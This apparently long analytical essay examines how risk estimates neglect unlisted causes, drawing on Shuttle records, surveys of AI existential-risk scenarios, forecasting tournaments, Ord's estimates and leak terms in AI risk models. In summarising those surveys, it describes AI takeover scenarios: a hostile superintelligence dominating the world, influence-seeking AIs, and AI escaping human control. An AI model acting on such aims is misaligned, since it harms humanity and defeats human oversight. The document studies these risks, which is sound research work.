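Both risks in the Shuttle ratio are model estimates. If the 1 in 12 risk was right and stayed the same until Challenger, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was (11/12)²⁴, or about 12%. That could easily have happened, but it could also mean that the hindsight model slightly overstates the risk. The figure for known risks uses present-day probabilities of rocket failure and debris strikes, which describe a Shuttle that engineers had already repaired. An analyst in 1986 who knew about the O-rings might have chosen a higher number, and then the ratio would be less than 5.

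Nobody did a risk analysis for most of the rockets, so Benjamin and colleagues inferred the known risk from the shape of the failure record. They say that other methods give quite different estimates of the initial failure rate. They examined only three rocket families closely, and the ratios of total to known risk were about 10 for Soyuz and Molniya, 3 for Atlas and 1 for Delta. Their explanations, such as the Soviet rush to launch, are plausible, but anyone could find some difference between three programs after seeing the results. The margin table is based largely on these same cases, so they can't be used to test it.

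Selection is also a problem, because researchers go back to old risk estimates for technologies that had memorable accidents and have less reason to check the estimates for a dam or a chemical plant that never failed. For a fairer test, researchers would collect many risk analyses written before any accidents, decide in advance how to classify the causes, and follow all the analyzed systems for decades.

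Even allowing for these objections, risk estimates for new and complicated systems have tended to be too low, sometimes several times too low. Omitted causes explain part of the error, but how much is uncertain. This evidence doesn't support a standard figure for the "other" category.

### A technology that changes every year

It's even harder to borrow a number for AI. The NASA table applies only when the known risks have been analyzed thoroughly and the results are in line with the record of similar systems, and AI has no record of catastrophes to compare with. If the table did apply, a company racing its competitors to develop new AI systems would probably belong in one of the bottom two rows, with 80% to 90% of the risk outside the analysis. Some AI risk models also leave out the leak term for unlisted paths, and many of their other numbers are guesses, so multiplying their results by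 5 wouldn't give a reliable safety margin.

Risk falls with experience only when much the same vehicle flies repeatedly. The Delta rocket did well from the start because its designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an older rocket, Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches. A new AI model might likewise be safer from the start if its developers keep the reliable parts of earlier models and fix the rest.

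Changes can also make a mature system less safe. In the late 1990s, a government directive led NASA to stop using Freon to apply foam to the Shuttle's fuel tank. More debris began to hit the orbiter, and the estimated risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013) found that the risk had changed in steps rather than declining smoothly.

AI developers may change a great deal from one model to the next. McCormick, Graydon and colleagues (2023) warn in *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty* that novelty in aviation may hide "unknown unknowns", and a new model's abilities are novel almost by definition. According to comments in the NRC's records on a study of reactor precursors from 1969 to 1979, failure rates from a past period may have little relevance for equipment that has since changed significantly.

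It's also unclear what would count as a flight for an AI system. A chatbot may answer millions of questions a day, but those questions provide little evidence about a situation that none of them involves. Similarly, the Shuttle's 24 successful launches were poor evidence of how its O-rings would perform on an unusually cold morning.

AI companies could still measure what share of smaller failures come from causes they hadn't listed. Before releasing a model, a company could publish a list of the ways it expects the model to go wrong, with a probability for each and for "anything else". After a year, outsiders could sort the incidents into those whose causes were missing from the list, those whose causes were rated too unlikely, and those involving failures wrongly treated as independent. A few rounds would show whether the probability for "anything else" was consistently too low and whether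 it shrank from one model to the next. The results might not hold for catastrophes, which could have different causes from everyday failures, but they would at least be evidence about AI.

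## An AI risk survey that offered an "other" option

In an August 2020 survey, 75 AI safety researchers assumed that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and estimated how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. Their median estimate for "other scenarios" was 20%, higher than for any of the five scenarios listed (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021).

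The average answer for "other" was 25%, which may still have been too low. If the researchers discounted unlisted causes as heavily as the doctors did in the abdominal pain experiment, it should have been about 43%. If they instead leaned toward giving each option an equal share, it should have been about 31%. However, some of them used "other" for variations on the listed scenarios, which made the category look larger than it was.

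### Five scenarios and everything else

Clarke and colleagues invited 135 researchers, most of them at organizations that study AI safety or AI policy, and 56% replied. The list had five named scenarios:

- **Superintelligence:** a single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- **Influence-seeking AIs:** developers accidentally train many AIs to seek influence, and humans die out or lose control once those AIs are capable enough.
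- **Easy-to-measure goals:** AIs pursue goals that are simple to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
- **War:** AI makes a war between humans more likely or more destructive.
- **Misuse:** someone deliberately uses AI to do harm, other than in a war of that kind.

Clarke and colleagues chose these five scenarios because they had been the most prominent in earlier discussions, which doesn't necessarily make them the most likely. The sixth option was "other scenarios", and respondents could describe what they had in mind.

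The median for each listed scenario was between 10% and 12.5%. The means were higher, between 15% and 18%, and the mean for "other" was 25%. With six categories, an equal share is 16.7%, so the means for the five listed scenarios look as if everyone had split the probability evenly.

The scenarios' average probabilities came out nearly equal because researchers disagreed about which scenarios were likely, and their disagreements roughly canceled out. Nearly all (96%) gave at least one scenario 10% or less, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. For the superintelligence scenario, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%.

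The respondents weren't confident in their answers either. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answered at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds on a fair die).

Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the unpublished full paper, adds that people tended to worry more about scenarios close to their own work. Those in government and policy were more concerned about war and misuse, and those in technical fields about AIs that optimize for the wrong thing. The differences were modest, about 15% compared with 10%. If people also find such scenarios easier to imagine, "other" is at a disadvantage because nobody specializes in it.

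The respondents gave these views in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. Of the respondents, 69% had already lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field.

### Why a large share can still be too small

Unlike the students who saw the full car tree, the AI researchers gave "other" more than an equal share, by both the median and the mean. This is good evidence that they took the category seriously. They had reason to, since most of them knew how new their field was, and some had spent years trying to think of ways AI could go wrong.

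The survey doesn't show that respondents gave "other" enough probability. They all saw the same list, so there is no comparison group to show how much it should have received. At best, one can borrow a correction from experiments on other topics.

Both of the main theories imply that the reported share was too low. Under support theory, people discount causes that aren't named. The other theory is that people's answers are pulled toward equal shares. The reported 25% is above the equal share of 16.7%, so that pull would have lowered it.

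This sensitivity test illustrates the effect of the discount and is not an estimate of the true share. It divides the reported odds of "other" by w, the fraction of their weight that unlisted causes keep. If "other" has a 25% share, its odds against the listed scenarios are 25 to 75, or 0.33. With the doctors' w of 0.45, the corrected odds are 0.33/0.45, or 0.74, which is a share of about 43%.

For the pull toward equal shares, with λ (the weight on equal shares) at 0.4, the correction is

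(25% − 0.4 × 16.7%) / 0.6 ≈ 31%.

The table repeats both calculations with other values and with the median as a starting point.

| Assumption | "Other" if the reported share is 20% | "Other" if the reported share is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 20% | 25% |
| Equal shares, λ = 0.3 | 21% | 29% |
| Equal shares, λ = 0.4 | 22% | 31% |
| Doctors' discount, w = 0.45 | 36% | 43% |
| Mechanics' discount, w = 0.36 | 41% | 48% |
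| Students' discount, w = 0.18 | 58% | 65% |

The corrections shouldn't be combined. The values of w come from raw answers, which may already be somewhat biased toward equal shares, so applying both could correct for the same bias twice.

If the share for "other" should be 29%, the breakdown is roughly right, but if it should be 48%, the researchers' own answers imply that nearly half of the danger came from scenarios that weren't on the list.

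The survey gives a reason to doubt the λ of 0.4. Someone with that λ would give every category at least 6.7%, but 77% of the respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. If the formula holds for individuals, those people had a λ of at most 0.3, and the correction is no more than about four points. This is a little surprising given how unsure they were, because in the stock index experiment the people who knew least relied most on equal shares.

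The 43% discount is harder to check. It comes from doctors given a list that left out familiar diseases such as appendicitis, while Clarke and colleagues say that most scenarios respondents described under "other" had no public write-up. People may discount obscure possibilities more than familiar ones, in which case 43% is too low.

However, for a researcher whose favorite scenario isn't on the list, "other" works much like a named category, and they could underestimate it only slightly. The people who gave "other" the largest shares may well have had a specific scenario in mind.

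Applying w to an average also overstates the correction when people disagree. Suppose half of the researchers had said 5% and the other half 45%, for an average of 25%. Correcting that average gives 43%, but correcting each answer separately gives about 10% and 65%, which average 37.5%.

A larger share for "other" doesn't change the total risk. Astral Codex Ten reports that the same respondents put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at a median of about 10%. If the total is 10%, a 25% share for "other" is 2.5 percentage points, and a 43% share is 4.3 points. The extra 1.8 points come out of the listed scenarios.

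### What the respondents meant by "other"

All these calculations assume that the reported 25% belonged to scenarios outside the list, but some of it didn't. At least a few respondents described their "other" scenario as a variation on one of the first three, so those answers should have gone under that scenario.

Samuel Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, drew on all the descriptions that respondents wrote and found several recurring ideas:

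- Society automates critical infrastructure and becomes fragile, so that failures spread.
- Values, institutions and human abilities gradually erode.
- AI systems achieve the goals people specify, but with harmful side effects.
- AI bureaucracies run things without human oversight.
- AI makes the world too stable, with a bad social order that nobody can change.

The third of these is very close to the listed scenario about easy-to-measure goals, and the fourth could overlap with it too. The first two are harder to match to any scenario on the list.

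Misplaced answers would cancel the discount only if 12 of the 25 points reported for "other", or nearly half, belonged to listed scenarios. The doctors' correction would then raise the remaining 13 points back to 25. A few misplaced answers wouldn't be enough, unless the people who gave them assigned "other" very large shares.

The survey's definition of an AI catastrophe may also have inflated the "other" category, because it covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader commenting on a copy of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* pointed out that this seems to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a safe, advanced AI would have prevented if anyone had built one. The survey's designers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so in the instructions. One respondent remembered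 being unsure what to do about them.

A war like that doesn't fit under "war", because that option covered only wars that developments in AI had contributed to. It would go under "other", along with any asteroid or plague that better AI could have stopped. A respondent who read the definition broadly could therefore give "other" a large share without believing that the list had missed any way for AI to do harm.

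Clarke also mentioned that he and his colleagues had asked people not to estimate the probability of any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. That rule is sensible for "war" but odd for "other", since nobody can spend an hour on a scenario that hasn't occurred to them. If people with nothing particular in mind skipped "other", the average came mostly from people who had an unlisted scenario to suggest, and they probably gave the category a higher probability than the rest would have.

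The reasons to think the reported share was too high are specific to this survey, while the reasons to think it was too low come from experiments on cars, patients and stock indexes. It isn't obvious which should carry more weight. Clarke and colleagues say they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again, and that people should treat the findings with caution.

Describing the unlisted scenarios in detail doesn't necessarily make them seem more dangerous. Martin wrote stories for many of them and scored their plausibility and severity based on what he calls initial intuition. He considered gradual decay quite plausible but, apart from the spread of dangerous weapons, less likely to end in an existential catastrophe, because he saw no clear path from diffuse harms to a permanent disaster. He worried most about war, which was already on the list.

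### Scenarios that became prominent later

Another way to judge the list is to see what it missed, by comparing the wording of its five scenarios with several that researchers have proposed or popularized since 2020.

The best known is probably gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need human workers, consumers and citizens. As AI replaces people in those roles, institutions have less reason to serve them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies, for example, has little incentive to listen to its voters. Humans could eventually lose their influence permanently, even if no AI plotted to take it.

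The scenario on the 2020 list closest to gradual disempowerment is the one about easy-to-measure goals, which is also slow and ends in a permanent loss of influence. But in that scenario the AIs pursue the wrong goals. Kulveit and colleagues say that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. The list does not include a version in which every AI follows instructions and the institutions drift anyway.

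A second example is a scenario from a 2025 paper by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarizes it as a buildup of less severe harms, including manipulation, surveillance, security threats and economic disruption, that wear down society until it collapses. Some of these harms involve misuse, but no single act of misuse causes the catastrophe, so most of this scenario would also have gone under "other".

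Concern has grown about AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize a country and keep control of it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, lists the centralization of power among the five risks expected to do the most severe harm within five years. A coup is deliberate, so it fits the wording of "misuse", and Astral Codex Ten took that category to include dictators who use AI to crush dissent forever and billionaires who become a permanent ruling class. Yet Martin found unchangeable, oppressive regimes among the "other" answers, so researchers with the same fear apparently put it in different categories.

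| Later scenario | Closest scenario in 2020 | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coup | Misuse | Yes, but some respondents put similar scenarios under "other" |
| Gradual disempowerment | Easy-to-measure goals | Only if the AIs have the wrong goals |
| Accumulation of smaller harms | Misuse | Mostly not |

Each of the five scenarios involves either AIs with bad goals or people who set out to do harm. The list mainly missed disasters that need neither, such as gradual disempowerment, the accumulation of smaller harms, and a collapse of automated infrastructure. This is a large gap, but some respondents described such disasters in 2020. For them, the "other" option covered causes that they already had in mind but the designers had omitted.

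A scenario can become prominent without being likely. Jedlička argues that both gradual accounts are improbable as written because they assume that people will let the decline happen. He expects people to organize, resist and fight over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist. If he is right, gradual disempowerment should add little to the probability of "other", but the upheaval he expects might add some, unless it turned into a war.

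Recent history suggests more strongly that lists of AI scenarios go out of date. In 2021, Clarke and colleagues wrote that almost every scenario except superintelligence had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. A 2015 survey might therefore have listed only superintelligence. The 2020 respondents gave that scenario an average of 15% to 18%, so by their estimates, "other" should have received more than 80% on the 2015 list.

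That comparison makes the 2020 respondents look a little better than they should, since they had hindsight and most had thought superintelligence more likely when they entered the field. People in 2015 could also easily have named war and terrorism. Still, a list that needed four new entries within a few years was probably incomplete in 2020 too.

### Newer surveys in other formats

No later survey of AI experts appears to have repeated the 2020 format, which assumed a catastrophe had happened and asked for each scenario's share of the probability, with an "other" category for the rest. One later survey had 272 experts rate 24 risks one by one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) measures how convincing experts find different scenarios, so it doesn't give shares.

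The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* comes a little closer. Between May and June 2026, the institute asked AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Accidental infrastructure failures had no category of their own in 2020. But an event that kills 50 people is far less severe than an existential catastrophe, and their most likely causes may differ.

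The most recent example, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026), surveyed 241 language models instead of people and had no "other" category. It asked for the most likely primary cause of an AI catastrophe, and each answer had to be one of four options: malicious use, a competitive race to deploy AI, failures within organizations, or AI that escapes human control. Loss of control got 88% of the answers and the competitive race got 10%.

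Those figures don't show how the risk is divided among the causes. A model that assigned a 40% probability to loss of control and 20% to each of the other three causes would name loss of control every time. Kauk's 88% would be the same if every model put a fifth of the risk outside the four categories, because none of them could choose an answer outside those four.

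## Surveys that rate each risk separately, and how their parts compare with the total

Some surveys ask people to rate each risk separately instead of dividing 100% among the risks. For the recent paper *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Alexander Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks this way. The experts' ratings are compatible with almost any overall chance of catastrophe of about one in five or higher.

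Two surveys about threats to humanity in general asked for the total risk as well as the risk from each cause. In both, the total was higher than the sum of the causes, so respondents may have left some room for unlisted causes. It's hard to say how much, because subtracting the sum from the total can leave a gap even when nobody believes in an unlisted cause.

### Twenty-four risks and no line for anything else

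Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, experts split 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm, such as a global collapse of democracy. Experts did this once for "business as usual" and once assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. The table gives the average probability they assigned to catastrophe for six of the risks.

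| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | at least 5% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and all 24 were above 5%.

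The study's methods include no step for adding a risk or rating "anything else", although experts could write comments. Saeri and colleagues took their list from the MIT AI Risk Repository, partly because its designers meant it to be "collectively exhaustive". But Saeri and colleagues also say that the repository's 24 categories could hold "most" of the 1,725 risks its compilers had collected, and that not every catastrophic scenario fits the categories neatly.

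These categories are broad enough that even a surprising disaster would often fit into one of them. Gradual disempowerment, which the 2020 survey of AI researchers mostly missed, could go under "loss of human agency and autonomy". A society weakened by many smaller harms at once is harder to place. Most of those harms are on the list, but experts rated each one separately, and no category covers their combined effect.

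### Why the ratings don't determine a total

Suppose that the risks are fully nested, so that any catastrophe on the list would also count as a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then just the highest rating, 21.5%. If the risks are independent instead, with 18 of them at 10% and six at 5%, the chance is

1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 89%.

Those ratings are minimums, and using the published figures for individual risks raises the result to about 94%. It could reach 100% if different kinds of catastrophe tended to occur in different circumstances. The 24 ratings add up to more than 250%, so anyone who accepts them all should expect, on average, two or three risks to reach the catastrophic level within five years.

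Between those cases, the total depends on what the risks have in common. Suppose there's a 25% chance that AI development gets badly out of control. If it does, 18 of the risks have a 34% chance of catastrophe each and the other six have 17%. If it doesn't, the chances are 2% and 1%. Averaged over both possibilities, the ratings are still 10% and 5%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 51%.

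The definitions make it very unlikely that the risks are fully independent. "Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm from malicious people, misaligned AI or technical failure, so it overlaps with both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "AI misalignment". Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon, which plausibly belongs under both capabilities and weapons. Other entries are conditions that make disasters more likely. For example, weak regulation could let companies race, which could lead one of them to release an unsafe model that a terrorist could use to make a pathogen. An expert could reasonably count that disaster under four headings.

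Full nesting is also implausible. One of the 18 risks is environmental harm, which includes the energy that data centers use, and an environmental catastrophe doesn't require an AI with dangerous capabilities. If catastrophes from environmental harm and from dangerous capabilities never happened together, the total would be at least 31.5%.

Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high chance of at least one catastrophe from the 18 ratings. They say this joint probability "was not assessed" and that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

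The missing total also matters for policy. Pragmatic precautions nearly halve the chance of a catastrophe, from 21.5% to 12%, if the risks are nested, but reduce it only from about 94% to 81% if the risks are independent.

### Inflated ratings and missing causes

Probabilities for separate AI risks can add up to 250% without being wrong, because several of the risks could happen and one disaster can fall under several headings. The Tel Aviv physicians' total of 164% for one heart attack patient was a mistake because only one of the outcomes they rated could happen.

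The individual ratings may still be too high, because experts may have leaned toward equal shares. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, so an equal split would give "catastrophic" 20%. Earlier, a weight of 0.25 on equal shares fitted the answers of professional decision analysts. With that weight, an expert would give "catastrophic" 5% even for a risk they thought could never cause a catastrophe. The average rating for "catastrophic" was at least 5% for every risk, even with precautions.

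That match could be a coincidence. The experts weren't simply splitting their points evenly across the five severity levels, although the two highest ratings, 21.5% and 21.0%, are also close to the 20% an even split would give. An even split would also give an average severity of 3, and both of those risks scored 3.49. At least one expert left some levels empty, giving unfair discrimination a 70% chance of substantial harm, a 30% chance of severe harm and no chance of catastrophe.

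The threshold may also have raised some ratings. A loss of $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year, and one expert wrote that AI-enabled financial scams already cost more than that. If that is right, scams are already causing losses at a rate that counts as a "catastrophe", though few people would consider them as serious as a million deaths.

Another possible cause, which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, is that experts rated only their own fields and may be unusually worried about them. But when all 272 experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI came eighth, while severity ratings from those who knew the subject put it only 20th. This suggests that specialists may be less alarmed than outsiders about some risks, although the two questions differed.

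Whether inflated ratings or missing causes distort a total more depends on how much the risks overlap.

| Change | Total if risks are independent | Total if risks are nested |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings as given (18 at 10%, six at 5% for the independent case) | 89% | 21.5% |
| Correct for a 0.25 weight on equal shares | 71% | 22% |
| Add an unlisted risk of 10% | 90% | up to 31.5% |

If a survey lists many independent risks, adding one more hardly changes the total, because at least one of the others would probably have happened anyway. But slightly exaggerating every rating changes the total a lot. If the risks are nested, the total is just the highest rating, which is so close to an equal share that the correction barely changes it. Adding a separate, unlisted risk then changes the total a lot. Since AI risks overlap a good deal, leaving out an "other" category could be a serious mistake even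 on a list of 24.

### Surveys that asked for the total as well

If people estimate both the total risk and the risk from each listed cause, subtracting the listed risks from the total should show roughly how much they allow for everything else. Two earlier surveys make this calculation possible, but the Delphi study doesn't.

The first is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In the tournament, "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people survived. In a post written with the institute, Rose Hadshar reports the superforecasters' median probabilities for both outcomes by 2100.

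| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the causes | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total, from a separate question | 9.05% | 1% |
| Total minus sum | 1.07 points | 0.53 points |

The gap is about 12% of the total for catastrophe and 53% for extinction. Adding the probabilities of each cause makes more sense for extinction, which can happen only once. Two catastrophes could happen by 2100, so the sum may count some futures twice. If the causes are independent, the chance of at least one listed catastrophe is 7.8%, and the gap grows slightly to 1.3 percentage points.

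A full calculation for the experts would need their estimates for every cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives their median totals as 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction. AI experts put extinction from AI at 3%, and a reader's comment on the announcement gives the nuclear experts' median for nuclear extinction as 0.55%. That leaves about 2.5 percentage points of the extinction total for pathogens, natural disasters and anything unlisted. But the total comes from experts in all the fields, while the AI estimate comes from AI experts and the nuclear estimate from nuclear experts.

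Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, provides another incomplete comparison. According to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the site's forecast in March 2026 was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about three points. The other two points cover nuclear war, pandemics and any unlisted causes.

The second survey with a total is older and less formal. At a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 from each of eight causes and overall. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report these medians:

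- 5% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology
- 5% for superintelligent AI
- 4% for all wars
- 2% for an engineered pandemic
- 1% for nuclear wars
- 0.5% for a nanotechnology accident
- 0.05% for a natural pandemic
- 0.03% for nuclear terrorism

The estimates for the separate risks add up to 17.6%, and the median for the total was 19%, a gap of 1.4 points, or about 7% of the total. However, "all wars" already includes nuclear wars, and leaving out the separate line for nuclear wars increases the gap to 2.4 points. Many attacks with nanotechnology weapons would also count as wars. If the nuclear and nanotechnology lines already cover everything under "all wars", and the "all wars" line is left out instead, the gap is 5.4 points, or 29% of the total.

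Sandberg and Bostrom did not try to list all the biggest risks, and they invited participants to suggest more. Several suggested a totalitarian world government, disasters caused by climate change, resource shortages, or "other risks", including unknowable ones. A total only 1.4 points above the sum would be a small allowance for all of these.

### What can go wrong when subtracting medians

The median total can differ from the sum of the medians for each cause even if nobody believes in an unlisted cause. Suppose one forecaster expects a 10% chance of extinction from AI and none from anything else. A second says the same about nuclear war, and a third about pandemics. All three give a total of 10%, so the median total is 10%. For each cause, two of the three answers are zero, so every median is zero. If we subtract the sum of these medians from the median total, we wrongly attribute the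 whole 10% to unlisted causes.

The error disappears only if ranking the forecasters from most to least worried gives exactly the same order for every cause. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people in the XPT who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens, which should reduce the error.

The superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2050 was 0.3%. Their estimates for AI, nuclear weapons and other natural causes add up to 0.04%. Hadshar gives no figure for pathogens by 2050, but even adding their whole risk up to 2100 would bring the sum to only 0.05%. Unlisted causes would then make up more than 80% of the total by 2050, compared with 53% by 2100. It's hard to see why superforecasters would think that unlisted causes dominate so heavily in the next few decades and then become less important. Rounding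 and the mismatch between medians are more likely explanations for the difference.

The institute left the pathogen questions out of the tournament because its funders worried that discussing them could spread dangerous information. Most participants answered them later in a separate survey, without the months of discussion that preceded the other forecasts.

Some of the gap also comes from well-known causes that are not on the list. The XPT figures, for example, have no line for climate change. Forecasters may also have counted a disaster with several causes, such as a famine that leads to a war and then a pandemic, in the total but not under any one cause.

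Separate rating could also make the gap too small. If people exaggerate each cause when they rate it alone, the sum is too high, and less of the total remains for everything else. Asking for percentages may discourage very small answers, in which case a long list of unlikely causes could add up to far too much. In the institute's survey of the public, people who gave odds, such as one in a million, put extinction risks about six orders of magnitude lower than people who gave percentages. An institute employee thought the effect would be weaker for experts and superforecasters, but the tournament didn't test that.

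These gaps are also small next to the disagreement between groups. The superforecasters' gap for extinction is about half a percentage point, while their total differs from the experts' by five points. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did little to change either group's views. There is also no obvious reason to prefer one group's numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025, though those questions covered only the near term.

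A better method would be to subtract the probabilities each person gave to the separate causes from that person's total, then look at the spread of the results. This would avoid the problem with medians, but not the rounding or the inflated ratings.

### Toby Ord's estimate for unforeseen risks

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. He gave unforeseen risks from human activity a separate estimate of 1 in 30, rather than subtracting the named risks from the total. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that this is about 33 times his estimate for either nuclear war or climate change, each of which he put at 1 in 1,000.

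Ord gave a separate estimate of 1 in 50 for "other" risks from human activity. This category covers dangers he could name, namely dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. He kept these apart from risks that no one has thought of, whereas most surveys combine the two under "other" if they include them at all.

Ord's estimates are also a test of subtraction, because they all come from one person and none is a median. He put the total at 1 in 6 (16.7%).

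| Source of risk | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each | 0.3% |
| Natural pandemics and other natural risks | 1 in 10,000 each | 0.02% |
| Sum without unforeseen risks | | 15.7% |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |

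Subtracting the sum from the total leaves 1 percentage point for unforeseen risks, but Ord's figure for them is 3.3%. Including that figure brings the sum to 19%, which is more than his total. If he treated the risks as independent, they combine to about 17.8%, and rounding could account for the remaining difference. Ord meant his numbers to show only the right order of magnitude and said that each could easily be a factor of 3 too high or too low. That precision is reasonable for this subject, but it means that subtracting even a careful person's estimates for each cause from their total can't give the remainder to within a few points.

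Ord's explicit figure is 20% of his total, the same as the AI researchers' median share for "other scenarios" in 2020. The match doesn't mean much, because Ord was considering every human-caused threat and the researchers only AI. Some of the researchers also used "other" for scenarios they could describe.

A risk listed separately in one set of estimates can be part of the "other" category in a later one, as happened with nanotechnology. In 2008, the Oxford participants gave nanotechnology weapons and accidents a combined 5.5% chance of causing human extinction, slightly more than they gave AI. Twelve years later, Ord put nanotechnology in a group of five risks with a combined 2%. The 2008 estimates come from different people and cover a narrower outcome than Ord's, but the participants may have given too much weight to a danger that was prominent at the time. If so, their estimate for nanotechnology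 was too high, and their allowance for unlisted causes may also have been too low.

The estimate for an unnamed category is also difficult to revise. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) updated his view of the risks from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. He did not include unforeseen risks, although he had originally considered them as dangerous as engineered pandemics.

Ord's estimates also don't show how much of the danger from AI lies outside the familiar scenarios. His book focuses on an AI system that seizes control, but it also mentions a slow slide into a future run by AI and the deliberate misuse of powerful systems. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* finds it unclear whether his 1 in 10 estimate covers those. If it doesn't, some of the AI risk may be in the "other" category, which includes dystopias, or missing from the table.

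## Quantitative AI risk models and the language models that supply their estimates

Someone who estimates a total risk directly, as Toby Ord did, can leave room for causes that nobody has listed. A model that builds the total from listed paths omits those causes unless the modeler adds a number for everything else. In SaferAI's 2025 method for modeling AI-enabled cyberattacks, that number is zero. Its developers also argue that new kinds of attack will make up little of the risk over the next 12 months. That is plausible for ordinary cyberattacks over that period, but not for later years or for AI that escapes human control.

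Some quantitative AI risk models get their estimates from language models, whose probabilities don't always add up to 100% when they should. In a 2026 test with three options, exactly one of which had to be true, one system's probabilities added up to 114% on average and another's to 71%. No test so far appears to have included a catch-all category.

### Where a leak enters the arithmetic

An attack usually takes several steps, all of which have to succeed. Modelers join these steps with an AND gate and multiply their probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. An attacker might have a 50% chance of getting into a network, a 40% chance of then taking over its servers, and a 25% chance of then locking up the data. The chance of completing all three steps is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5%.

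Suppose two other paths have chances of 8% and 10%, and any one of the three is enough. An OR gate joins them. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.90 ≈ 21%.

A leak term enters the OR gate as one more path. With a leak of 10%, the total is

1 − 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 29%.

The total rises by 8 points instead of 10 because a listed path would sometimes have succeeded anyway. This overlap grows with the listed risk, so a leak adds the most to the total when the estimated risk from the listed paths is low.

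| Total from listed paths | With a 1% leak | With a 10% leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 11% |
| 21% | 22% | 29% |
| 80% | 80% | 82% |

A leak also makes a safety measure look less useful. If a company completely blocks the 10% path, the total without a leak falls from 21% to 13%, a cut of about two-fifths. With the leak, it falls from 29% to 21%, a cut of just over a quarter.

Single steps can have leaks too. If the attacker has a 10% chance of completing each of the three steps in some way the modeler didn't consider, the steps' probabilities rise to 55%, 46% and 32.5%, and the path's probability rises from 5% to about 8%. Small omissions at each step can therefore combine into a large underestimate, even in a model that lists every path.

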